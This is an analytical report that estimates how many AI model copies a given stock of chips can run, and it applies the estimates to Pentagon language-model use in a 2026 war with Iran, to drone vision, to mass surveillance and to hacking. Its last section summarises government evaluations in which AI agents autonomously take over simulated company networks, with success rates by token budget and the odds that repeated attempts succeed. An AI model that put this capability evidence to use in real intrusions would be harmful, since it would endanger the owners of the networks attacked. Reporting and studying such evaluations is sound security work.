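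Those sessions follow the timing of the originals, including pauses while a person was thinking, so many of the 384 were probably idle at any moment. To count copies that work without a break, the formula requires the number of tokens a busy agent uses per second. Suppose the agent takes in 88,000 tokens, writes 413 at 50 tokens per second and then waits one second for a program to finish. This step lasts a little over nine seconds, so the agent uses about 9,500 tokens per second, nearly all of them cached input. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300*, with results up to 29 September 2026, gives 71,955 tokens per second per chip at that speed, a total that appears to include cached input. One B300 therefore runs about 7.5 busy agents. This result could easily be off by a factor of two because it treats medians as averages.

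The two kinds of token count are easy to mix up. On single questions with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* gives 1,599 tokens per second per chip. The B300 figure of 71,955 is 45 times as high, mostly because it counts cached text, which takes the chip very little computation. Dividing 71,955 by the 50 tokens per second that a user sees would give 1,439 copies per chip, almost 200 times too many.

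### Larger models and faster replies

Kimi K3 has 1.75 times as many parameters as DeepSeek V4 Pro, but the computing power needed to run it rises by much more than that. Morph's *InferenceX, explained*, which copies SemiAnalysis data, lists 6,083 tokens per second per B300 for K3 on the agent test at 50 tokens per second per user, a twelfth of the V4 Pro figure. Quilici and colleagues attribute part of the difference to immature software, so it should shrink. For now, if K3 agents read and write as much as V4 agents, a B300 can run only 0.6 of an agent, so a force needs two chips for each busy agent.

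The table puts these cases side by side, all at 82% utilisation.

| What the copies do | Chip | Eight chips | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat on DeepSeek V3 or R1 (671 billion parameters) | H800 | 335 | 42,000 | 4.2 million |
| Coding agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion), 27,000 tokens of input on average | GB300 | 377 | 47,000 | 4.7 million |
| The same agents | H200 | 9 | 1,100 | 115,000 |
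| Busy coding agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, 88,000 tokens of input | B300 | 49 | 6,200 | 620,000 |
| The same busy agents on Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) | B300 | 4 | 520 | 52,000 |

(The eight-chip figures for the H800 and GB300 are shares of a larger group, since neither result comes from a single node.)

All these copies run at modest speeds, and a force that wants faster answers gets fewer of them. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* compares batching users' requests to a bus, which carries many passengers cheaply but makes each of them wait at every stop, while a race car carries one or two people quickly at great expense. In one of the firm's tests, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut a chip's total output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second, so the chip could serve only about one three-hundredth as many users.

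For busy agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, B300 throughput drops sharply from 71,955 at 50 tokens per second per user to 11,247 at 75. The best results at those two speeds come from different software, so tuning may account for some of the drop. At 200 tokens per second, throughput is 4,418. A B300 that runs about 15 agents at 30 tokens per second therefore runs 0.15 of an agent at 200. Each agent finishes its steps nearly five times faster, but the chip does only a twentieth as much work.

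Linking chips across a rack softens the trade-off between total throughput and speed per user. For a newer release of V4 Pro, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Chip comparison* gives 82,770 tokens per second per GB300 chip at 103 tokens per second per user, about ten times the throughput of a B300 at a similar speed. GB300 throughput still drops to 6,029 tokens per second per chip at 234 tokens per second per user. A state with only separate eight-chip servers can still run plenty of slow agents, but far fewer fast ones.

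TileRT, a program that speeds up replies on ordinary Nvidia chips, is an extreme case. *InferenceX Articles* reports 340 tokens per second from a node of eight B200s running the Chinese model GLM-5. To reach that speed, the node handles only one request at a time.

Based on preview results, Nvidia claims that its next generation of chips, Vera Rubin, will have up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the GB300 on SemiAnalysis' agent test. Even without new hardware, running costs have been falling every year, so any count of copies per chip needs a date.

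### A hundred times more computing per task

The figures so far are for copies that use an ordinary amount of computing per answer. If each task uses 100 times as much, as in Ord's comparison of training and inference, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies. The number of chat copies on 100,000 chips falls from 4.2 million to 42,000, while 1,000 chips can serve 420 tasks at a time and a single node can serve three. For busy agents on Kimi K3, 100,000 chips would serve 520 tasks at a time.

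Ord notes that this can also be seen as a loss of speed. If the model does its extra thinking in one long chain, the chips run as many copies as before, but each copy takes 100 times as long to answer. At 21 tokens per second, a 2,000-token answer takes about a minute and a half, while one that needs 200,000 tokens takes more than two and a half hours. If the model could instead split the work into 100 parallel attempts and pick the best, the answer would arrive as fast as before but use the capacity of 100 copies. The amount of work finished per day falls by the same factor either way, but it could matter a great deal to a commander whether answers come late or there are fewer of them.

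A force doesn't have to use 100 times the computing on every task. According to Ord, extra computing helps most on tasks whose answers can be checked objectively, such as programming and some mathematics, and on tasks that take people a long time. Using 100 times the computing on only 1% of tasks roughly doubles the total computing needed, so the same chips can handle about half as many tasks.

### Are there "millions" of copies?

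In 2024, Amodei estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model could run "millions" of copies. Those chips now number in the hundreds of thousands. At DeepSeek's 2025 rates for chat, 100,000 H800s can run 4.2 million copies, so the estimate holds comfortably for a mid-sized model answering short questions.

This doesn't hold for agents on the largest open models. Half a million B300s would run about 260,000 busy agents on Kimi K3. If every task took 100 times more computing, the same chips would handle about 2,600 tasks at once. Software for K3 is likely to improve, which would raise both numbers.

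According to Ord, Amodei also thought that AI systems work at 10 to 100 times human speed. If speed were all that counted, 260,000 agents could then do the work of millions of people. Ord adds that a model that relies on inference scaling to reach human ability might be slower than a person.

For a smaller target, the number of chips needed still depends heavily on the choice of model and hardware. To keep 30,000 coding agents working, a force would need about 640 GB300 chips with DeepSeek V4 Pro and the shorter texts of the Artificial Analysis test. With the longer texts of the SemiAnalysis test, it would need about 4,900 B300s. With Kimi K3 and the same long texts, it would need about 57,000. Many governments could buy 640 chips, but fewer could buy 57,000.

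### What a copy is worth

The arithmetic doesn't show that one copy does the work of one soldier or analyst. At 21 tokens per second, a copy writes about 16 words per second, far faster than any person types, but its output may be wrong or may wait hours for an officer to read it. As Vaughan notes, Artificial Analysis measures speed and capacity, not whether the agents solve their problems. The server in the test replays recorded sessions, and an agent counts towards the total as long as its tokens arrive on time.

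Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, because they have the same weights. A thousand human analysts looking at the same photograph differ in training and experience, so their errors partly cancel out. If one copy of a model mistakes a decoy for a missile launcher, most of the others probably will too, and an enemy who discovers the mistake can exploit it wherever the model is used.

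Statistics gives a way to see how much this costs. When $n$ judges assess the same question and their errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, averaging their judgments reduces random error as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges would. With no correlation, a thousand judges count as a thousand. At a correlation of 0.1 they count as about ten, and at 0.5 as two. Those correlations are only illustrations, and the true value for copies of one model surely varies with the task. But once errors are correlated at all, adding copies to the same question soon stops helping. A force would learn more from asking two different models, or from a person with a different source of information.

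The formula doesn't apply when each copy has its own document to translate or its own network to search. In those cases, a thousand copies do a thousand times the work of one, though any faults in the model appear throughout their work.

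## How much AI did the US military use in the 2026 Iran war?

In the spring of 2026, the US military fought an air war against Iran with language models built into its targeting software. According to figures that officials released later, users of the Maven Smart System used about 20 billion tokens on the busiest day. A few hundred chips could process that many in a day, yet in May the Pentagon's chief AI officer said publicly that computing was a bottleneck.

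The US campaign, which the Pentagon called Operation Epic Fury, began in late February. According to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*, US forces used Maven to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That averages about 340 a day, but they struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. The think tank CSIS, in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, puts this at ten times what was possible before Maven. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, more modestly put the pace at more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If the forces of 2003 came anywhere near half the pace without Maven, the tenfold figure can't be right for strikes as a whole. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of what its AI produced in the war, so it's hard to say how many of the 13,000 strikes depended on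 it.

Much of Maven's targeting work uses computer vision rather than language models. Computer-vision models search satellite images and drone video and draw yellow boxes around possible targets. An officer can then choose a target, compare the weapons that could reach it and order the strike in the same program. Language models were added later. According to CSIS, they answer officers' questions in ordinary English, work through uploaded documents, suggest courses of action and look for patterns in thousands of detections. An unnamed official credits computer vision with a tenfold gain in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold gain. Tokens measure the work of generative AI, so the Pentagon's token counts probably leave out most of the work of finding targets in images.

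### Three token counts

The largest count is for peak daily use. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that daily use of Maven hit approximately 20 billion tokens "at one point". But the line under the article's headline describes users going through 20 billion tokens a day. Later articles, including IBTimes UK's *US Army Reimposes AI Limits Weeks After Burning Through 'Unlimited' Token Pool* (2026) and Suhy's *AI tokens are a consumable. The Pentagon should manage them like one*, took that as the average over the whole war, which would mean 760 billion tokens in 38 days.

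Two other official figures suggest a much lower average. The spokesperson said that peak daily use had risen by 4,425% from one month to the next, so the earlier peak was about 440 million tokens. In written testimony to Congress, Cameron Stanley, the chief AI officer who complained of the bottleneck, reported an eightfold rise in daily "AI data consumption" (Stanley 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). If he meant tokens on an average day, the wartime average was at most eight times 440 million, because the pre-war average can't have exceeded the pre-war peak. That is about 3.5 billion tokens, less than a fifth of the 20 billion wartime peak. This bound is rough because Stanley didn't define his term and the two figures may cover different networks.

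The second count is smaller and covers only the top-secret network. In a declaration to a federal court on 15 June, Stanley wrote that Maven users process nearly two billion tokens a day on that network, according to *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury in a Mississippi AI* (Terrill, 2026). He equated this to 1.5 billion words or up to six million pages. He was writing in the present tense more than two months after the 38 days ended, so the figure may describe June rather than the war.

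He also had a reason to stress how much the military needs AI, because the Justice Department wanted a court to dismiss a lawsuit against Elon Musk's company xAI. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had sued xAI for running 27 gas turbines in Mississippi without permits. The turbines power the data centres behind xAI's Grok models.

The third count, 894 million tokens a day, comes from a speech Stanley gave in May, quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute 'bottleneck' that could hinder AI proliferation*. It covers "agentic workflows", or work done by AI agents. Stanley didn't say which networks it includes, or whether it is an average or a peak. Some of these tokens may also be in the top-secret count, so adding the two could count them twice.

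The Pentagon hasn't said whether any of the token counts include text that a server rereads from its cache. A busy coding agent of the kind SemiAnalysis recorded uses about 9,500 tokens per second, nearly all of them cached. If the Pentagon counts cached text, 24 such agents working around the clock would have used as many tokens as all of Maven's users did on the peak day, and one agent would account for the 894 million. If it counts only new text, it would take about 330 agents to match the peak day and 15 to match the 894 million.

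It is unclear which model produced the tokens. In the declaration, Stanley credited a government version of Grok with helping US forces hit 2,000 targets in four days. But Gungor's *Pentagon reveals Musk's Grok AI used in Iran war* (2026) notes that the *Washington Post* reported in March that the Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) dates the xAI agreement to 23 February at the latest, only days before the war. Until then, Claude had been the only model on the military's most sensitive systems. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has said that connecting a new model to those systems takes a lot of work. Claude was therefore probably the main model used in the first days, though Grok may have run too. Claude's size is secret, so any estimate of the chips used has to allow for a large model.

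### From tokens to chips

The Pentagon's peak of 20 billion tokens in a day averages about 231,000 per second. DeepSeek's chat service handled 776 billion input and output tokens a day on an average of 227 nodes, each with eight H800 GPUs, or about 3.4 billion tokens per node. At that rate, the Pentagon's peak would have required about six nodes.

That assumes the Pentagon counted input and output together, in about the same proportions as DeepSeek's traffic. If all 20 billion tokens were output, the chips would also have had to process a great deal of uncounted input. DeepSeek averaged 8,575 output tokens per second per node across all its nodes, a rate that already accounts for processing input. At that rate, the peak day would have needed 27 nodes. The table applies both methods to the three counts.

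| Count | Tokens per second | H800 chips if the count includes input | H800 chips if it is output only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak day, 20 billion | 231,000 | 47 | 216 |
| Top-secret network, 2 billion | 23,100 | 5 | 22 |
| Agentic workflows, 894 million | 10,300 | 2 | 10 |

The smaller numbers are too low in practice, because DeepSeek's smallest complete set of servers has 176 chips. The rates are also for a mid-sized model with steady demand and one pool of chips. A military has busy hours, may use a much larger model, wants spare machines in case some fail, and can't lend chips on its top-secret network to users on an unclassified one. The next table starts from the higher figure for the peak day and allows generously for each of these differences.

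| Allowance, added to the rows above | Multiplier | H800 chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 216 |
| The busiest hour has three times the average load | 3 | 650 |
| The model is much larger | 12 | 7,800 |
| Half the chips stand in reserve | 2 | 15,600 |
| Three separate networks can each carry the whole load | 3 | 46,700 |

Only the multiplier for model size is based on a measurement, the twelvefold gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. The others are deliberately high guesses. The last row is almost certainly too high, since the 20 billion seems to be the total for all networks, and each would carry only part of it. Starting from 47 chips, the same multipliers give about 10,000.

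An H800 does as much arithmetic as an H100, so the highest estimate is 7% of the computing capacity at Amazon's New Carlisle site at the start of 2026, and the lower one is 1.5%. The 46,700 chips would draw about 60 megawatts before cooling. One of the largest centres in the Pentagon's planned AI Arsenal programme, at over 100 megawatts, could power them. Without the allowances, the estimate is 216 chips, which would draw less than 0.3 megawatts.

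Commercial users go through far more tokens than the Pentagon did. DeepSeek handled 39 times as many a day in early 2025, using about 1,800 chips on average. According to SemiAnalysis' *tokenbudgeting our conversations*, Meta employees used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, a daily average about 100 times the Pentagon's peak. The heaviest single user went through some 280 billion, or 9.3 billion a day, more than four times the traffic on the top-secret network. Much of that was waste, since employees competing on a leaderboard ran agents for hours just to burn tokens, but Meta evidently had the computing to spare.

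On these figures, a state with a few thousand good chips could probably have run the language models used in Epic Fury, so the campaign is poor evidence that war already takes a large stock of AI chips. It also shows little about how many chips a force would need to keep tens of thousands of agents working at once. Stanley told Congress that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general chatbot platform, had deployed over 60,000 agents, but he didn't say how many run at the same time. His examples of their tasks were looking up the US Code and giving guidance on the law of armed conflict.

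### "Compute is a bottleneck"

Stanley nevertheless described a shortage. "My biggest fear is really not the adversary at this point," he said in the May speech, then asked whether the Pentagon could keep up with its own troops' demand for AI. He compared the software to a Ferrari and computing to its fuel. "But compute is a bottleneck, and we are going to get after it," he said, according to DefenseScoop.

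The military could run short of chips even though its total need is small, if too few chips are connected to the right networks. A chip in a commercial data centre can't process top-secret documents until the Pentagon has approved the site, the software and the connection. In the same speech, Stanley listed authorisations to operate and to connect among the "bureaucratic roadblocks" his office was clearing, alongside computing capacity. The two billion tokens a day on the top-secret network would need roughly 300 to 1,600 chips, allowing for busy hours, a large model and a reserve. If the Pentagon had fewer than that in approved facilities, its users would have run short while American companies had hundreds of thousands of chips that they could not legally use for the work. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published how many chips it had in those facilities, so this explanation is consistent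 with the evidence but unproven.

The supply of approved models was narrow. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Michael told reporters that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor". It has since signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, to put their AI on classified networks. The agreements could bring more chips as well as more models, because several of the companies run large clouds.

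#### The Army's empty token pool

A contract can also limit a user's tokens when there are plenty of chips, as happened to the US Army in June 2026. The Army's chief information officer had announced unlimited tokens in May, but by mid-June the shared pool was empty and the limits were back. *WIRED* verified the internal email that announced this, according to TechRadar's *US Army forced to reinstate limits on AI token usage* (2026). Officials didn't know whether anyone would refill the pool after 1 October.

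The tokens were for Ask Sage, a platform that gives Army staff access to models from several companies for office work such as purchasing and personnel management. IBTimes UK reports that the pool held 100 million tokens and that each user started with at least 200,000 a month. At that allowance, the pool would last 500 people one month. One eight-chip node running at DeepSeek's rates could have processed the whole pool in 40 minutes to three and a quarter hours. At RAND's 2024 estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the computing would have cost under $500.

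At this level of use, the Army ran out because it had bought a limited number of tokens. It had said in its announcement of the platform, *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace*, that the chief information officer had procured "limited tokens" and that units could buy more after a trial. Suhy, the technology chief of a defence contractor, argues that the Pentagon bought AI like office software, by the seat and subscription, although each query uses up part of a finite supply. He adds that officials measured success by the number of tokens used, and that people who had used little of their allowance reportedly got emails urging them to use more. When the tokens ran out, the limits applied equally to everyone, whether they were tidying slides or working on a weapon.

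Suhy is promoting a point of view, and he repeats the mistake about 20 billion tokens a day, but his criticism of the contract is valid without that figure. He recommends keeping a reserve of tokens that routine users can't use and sending simple queries to cheaper models. This would let a force do more of its important work with the same number of tokens. We can learn little about Maven from the Army's trouble, because Ask Sage handled sensitive but unclassified office work in this case, under a separate contract.

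#### Growth, or a case for more money

Fast growth could make Stanley's worry reasonable even if the military had enough chips in May. Planners who expected a daily peak of 440 million tokens would have been unprepared for 20 billion. Maven had over 50,000 users by the time of his testimony. (CSIS projects roughly 80,000, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.) Stanley told Congress that the question now was how to extend AI-enabled warfare to more than three million users across the department. If all of them used as many tokens as Maven's users did on the peak day, the total would be 1.2 trillion a day. Processing that many tokens would take about 2,800 to 13,000 H800s before any allowances, and 600,000 to 2.8 million with all allowances included.

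Whether the Pentagon needs a few buildings or several of the world's largest data centres depends on how much the new users use AI. Most of the three million do far less analysis than people who plan air strikes, which makes the upper end implausible. But take-up is quick. Stanley testified in May that GenAI.mil had over 1.2 million users, and the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, put the number above 1.7 million nine months after the launch.

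Stanley was also seeking funding. He told the House subcommittee that the investments required "will be significant, because they must be", and the Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, a related battle-management system. Some of his claims in that testimony are imprecise. He claimed on one page that AI has shortened targeting "from days into seconds", and on the next that it has cut the time to synchronise targeting from weeks to hours. He may have meant different steps, but he didn't explain.

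His sworn declaration in June is weaker evidence of a shortage than it first looks. *Pentagon Official Admits Musk AI Tool Grok Was Used to Help Fire*, an article on the progressive news site Common Dreams, quotes him warning of "limited reserve compute capability". But he was describing what might happen if the plaintiffs won, and much of the harm he foresaw was to xAI's ability to train future versions of Grok. A military could have ample computing for inference and still worry that its supplier would fall behind in training.

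The bottleneck may still have been real. Data centres take years to build, so an official who expects use to keep multiplying has good reason to order chips early. Most likely, approved capacity on classified networks was tight, growth made it tighter, and Stanley described the problem in the way he thought would get it funded. If so, the Pentagon's problem was getting chips approved and paid for. The United States as a whole had plenty of chips, and a poorer state that approved its own more quickly could have avoided the same queue with a much smaller stock.

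### What else held the military back

Kane and Chaudhry think the harder limits are the people and procedures needed to adopt AI well. They argue that the Pentagon has removed rules that slowed adoption without building up either. Its January 2026 strategy requires forces to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release. When the number of companies approved for the highest classified networks rose from one to eight, the Pentagon did not expand its testing facilities, workforce or legal staff to match. A presidential memorandum in June made assurance, the work of checking that AI is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars, but it named no office to do that work and directed no funding to it.

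Testing a language model takes time because it does many tasks, and its reliability varies widely between them. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a test of how often models make things up. Leading models gave false answers to roughly 27 to 85% of short factual questions. When asked about things that don't exist, they invented answers up to 94% of the time. Officers may trust such a model too much because it writes fluently and supplies exact coordinates. Or they may notice a few errors and stop using it, which would leave their force with spare computing capacity even if it had few chips.

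Kane and Chaudhry argue that adoption is going badly, citing the Pentagon's failure to meet its own July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. The department has said nothing about the projects' progress. But the missed deadline could have many causes, including a shortage of computing. Their argument would be stronger with an example of a unit that had chips and an approved model but couldn't use them for lack of testing or trained staff.

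CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied how AI could help the Army resupply its artillery with ammunition and help air commanders with their 72-hour planning cycle. In both cases the main obstacle was getting the data. Much of it existed only in individual units, on PowerPoint slides or in spreadsheets that each unit had designed for itself, so more chips would not have given a model access to it.

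The best-known success with Maven also owed more to data than to computing. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the most efficient targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Maven had put data from many separate systems on one map. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, says that before this his analysts spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Even Stanley told Congress that the best computer-vision models "mean nothing inside a broken workflow". This is partly encouraging for a state with few chips, which can connect its databases without buying many more, but the same work took the Americans seven years, by Stanley's count.

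More computing doesn't improve the information used to choose targets. According to Breaking Defense, a strike on the first day of Epic Fury killed at least 175 people at a school next to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, reportedly because of outdated intelligence. More than 120 House Democrats wrote to the defence secretary on 12 March to ask, among other things, whether AI had identified the school as a target. There is no public evidence that a model had any part in the strike. Stanley didn't discuss it in his May speech, but he said he wants people and machines to catch each other's mistakes. The first day's pace of more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours meant a new one about every minute and a half. Staff had probably prepared many of them before the war began, which would have left more time for checking but also more time for the information to go out of date.

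## Which military tasks need many copies?

Many military tasks have no use for extra copies of a model, even when a force has the chips to run them. A threshold task ends with a single success. For example, a spy agency that wants one document from one network gains nothing from a second successful break-in. Such a task needs a certain amount of computing, and anything beyond that is wasted. In a volume task, such as translating intercepted phone calls, each copy works on its own item, so twice as many copies do twice the work until something else runs out, like the calls or the officers who check the translations. The argument that strong military AI will stay with compute-rich states therefore depends on volume tasks that matter in war and have few other limits.

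### Drones carry their own computers

Much of the AI nearest to the fighting needs no data centre. Several Russian weapons contain a Jetson, a small Nvidia computer module made for robots, according to component lists published by Ukraine's military intelligence service. DroneXL (2025) reports that a Jetson Orin in the V2U, an attack drone Russia used near the city of Sumy, recognises targets in the camera image without constant human input. The drone probably navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored images of the terrain. Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* links this method to Ukrainian jamming, which has made satellite navigation less dependable.

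Tom's Hardware describes a Jetson Orin in the Shahed MS001, an Iranian-designed attack drone. The Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group, says a Jetson also lets Russia's Lancet-3 drone seek and track objects. In August 2026, Ukrainian intelligence reported a Jetson in a new cruise missile, the S-71.

These finds show that a weapon carries a computer able to run a recognition model, but not how often it hits the right target. Levytska (2026), in *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile*, quotes the service as saying only that the part in the S-71 "may indicate" the use of AI. The service also has a reason to publicise such parts. In ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia's New Monokhrom Missile* (2026), it uses the find to call for tighter sanctions. An upgraded Shahed described in Ukrinform's *New deadly Shaheds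 now fitted with camera, AI* has a radio modem and equipment for sending video, so a person may still choose its targets. The published lists cover Russian weapons and don't include the chips in Ukraine's own drones.

iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV* gives $249 as the price of the V2U's module, though larger Jetson Orin modules cost more. At that price, the modules for a million drones would cost $249 million. Stanley told Congress that Ukraine builds millions of drones a year, many for less than $1,000 each. A module would add a quarter or more to the price of such a drone, which is a real cost but one that a state without a single data centre could pay. OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile* identifies the missile's module as a 16 GB version. That is enough memory for a small language model, and recognising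 a vehicle in an image takes far less.

Each drone runs one copy of the recognition model, so the number of drones sets the number of copies. A large stock of data-centre chips can't run these copies instead, because jamming may cut a drone's link to the data centre. The chips do help a state train the model and update it when the enemy changes its equipment or camouflage. Stanley's plan for the Pentagon's AI Arsenal includes regional centres of 10 megawatts or more, partly to adapt models to local data such as how equipment looks in the Pacific.

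Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, doubt that even training gives compute-rich states much of an edge in this field. They argue that narrow models built for one military purpose do that job better than general ones. Rules that apply only above a certain amount of training computing therefore miss these narrow models. The US threshold at the time was $10^{26}$ operations, which almost no model had reached. Israel's Gospel and Lavender, systems that proposed targets in Gaza, were not large general-purpose models, and Khlaaf and colleagues blame errors in such predictions for many civilian deaths. They also doubt that more computing brings new capabilities, though recent hacking tests are evidence against this. The weapons found in Ukraine support their position on recognising and selecting targets.

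### Staff work runs out of readers

Language models suit the paperwork of a headquarters. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, conclude that armed forces could directly adopt them for summarising and drafting documents. They asked Microsoft's Copilot, then based on GPT-4 Turbo, about its own military uses and assessed its answers. It summarised a handbook and a mission report well, but its answers to the same question changed from one day to the next. Johansson and Riihonen couldn't tell whether a language model would improve on the software that armies already use to manage stocks. Delay was another obstacle, and Copilot's answers came to favour long-term analysis over situations that need an immediate decision. A chatbot's account of its own uses is poor evidence, and newer systems answer faster, but the conclusion about documents is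 plausible because they tested it.

The number of readers limits how much model output a headquarters can use. An officer reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day covers 120,000 words, or about 160,000 tokens. Ten thousand such officers would read 1.6 billion tokens a day. At the rates of DeepSeek's chat service, about 21 H800 chips could generate that much. If the model used 100 times as much computing on each answer, it would take about 2,100.

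An agent might search thousands of documents to write one paragraph for an officer. Even so, US forces in the Iran war seem to have needed no more than a few thousand chips for Maven's language models.

Targeting has further limits, because somebody must approve a target and a weapon must hit it:

$$\text{strikes per day} \le \min(\text{targets found},\ \text{targets approved},\ \text{weapons available}).$$

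US forces struck 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, or about 340 a day. If a two-person team spent half an hour checking each target, the checks would take 170 hours of team time a day, or 21 teams on eight-hour shifts. If the software proposed 5,000 targets a day, the same teams would have two minutes for each. A government that dropped the check could use more copies of the software, but its forces would soon run out of weapons. At 5,000 strikes a day, US forces would have hit all 13,000 targets in less than three days.

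### Watching a thousand video feeds

Stanley recalls that in 2017 analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small anomalies. A thousand feeds running around the clock produce 24,000 hours of video a day, so a force with one analyst per screen, working eight-hour shifts, would need 3,000 people.

A rough estimate of the chips needed assumes that a large model looks at one frame per second from each of 1,000 feeds, that each frame takes up 1,000 tokens, and that the model writes a 50-token note on each frame. Models differ widely in how many tokens they use for an image, from a few hundred to several thousand. Under these assumptions, the model would read a million tokens per second and write 50,000. At DeepSeek's H800 rates, that takes 248 chips for reading and 27 for writing, which rises to about 340 chips in total at 82% utilisation. They would process more than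 four times as many tokens a day as Maven's users did on their busiest day.

The estimate depends heavily on the design. Processing one frame every ten seconds would take 34 chips, while processing all 30 frames per second of ordinary video would take about 10,000. The design that needs the fewest chips puts a small recognition model on each drone or at the receiving station. If that model passes on only the 1% of frames that contain something of interest, the large model needs three or four chips. All these figures are probably somewhat low, because DeepSeek's rates are for text and a model that handles images needs extra computing to turn each frame into tokens.

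The 340 chips for the thousand feeds would draw about 430 kilowatts before cooling. The AI Arsenal plan includes mobile units of up to one megawatt to analyse drone footage, sensor data and signals intelligence near the front, even when cut off from any network. On the same assumptions, one such unit could handle about 1,500 to 2,000 feeds after allowing for cooling. Each extra feed needs a drone, a radio link and a crew as well as about a third of a chip, and a battlefield force would probably run short of drones first.

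A police state could monitor many more feeds, since street cameras are cheap. Running a large model on a million feeds at one frame per second would take 340,000 H800s, equal to about half the computing capacity of Amazon's New Carlisle data centre at the start of 2026. Only a compute-rich state could do this, but most others could still run small recognition models at the cameras.

Intercepted speech takes less computing than video. People speak at about 150 words a minute, so a million hours of calls contain about 12 billion tokens. Once software has transcribed the calls, about 40 H800s could read them all within a day. Finding out how items relate to one another takes far more chips. If a service collects 100,000 reports a day, summarizes each in 500 words and has a model compare every pair, the model must check five billion pairs. Doing this within a day would take about 23,000 H800s,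 and twice as many reports would need four times as many chips. A sensible service would first use ordinary search software to discard unlikely pairs, and would lose only the connections that the software missed.

### One break-in takes little computing

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured how their success at hacking changes with the amount of computing they use. Its test The Last Ones simulates a company network in which the attacker already has a foothold. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. With a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model,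 Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished one simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos also finished a second simulated network, which no earlier model had done, in 3 of 10 attempts.

No model completed The Last Ones until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. Above such a minimum, each extra token helps less. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about five percentage points per doubling. At that rate, an attacker who could use ten times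 as many tokens per attempt as a rival would have a success rate about 18 percentage points higher.

Money is hardly an obstacle at this level. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens, but a run with the larger budget cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

The gains may also stop. AISI expected the first version of Mythos Preview to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, but McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, found that the newer version levelled off on The Last Ones before that limit. On AISI's 71 shorter hacking tasks, however, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. They also compared one long run with several short ones on the same total budget, though only for tasks outside hacking. Short parallel runs helped least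 in tasks such as programming, where the agent's changes to its environment persist. Changes also persist during a break-in, so a single long run probably suits it better.

To put this into chips, suppose an agent attacking a network reads and writes in the same proportions as SemiAnalysis's coding agents. It would use 100 million tokens in about three hours. One attempt would occupy one of Nvidia's B300 chips for 23 minutes with DeepSeek V4 Pro, or for about four and a half hours with the larger Kimi K3. (Neither is known to match Mythos Preview at hacking.)

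An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p = 0.3$, nine attempts give a 96% chance of at least one success. A single server with eight B300s could make them in an afternoon, even running Kimi K3. A hundred attempts would raise that chance by only about four percentage points, so an attacker with much more compute has almost no advantage here.

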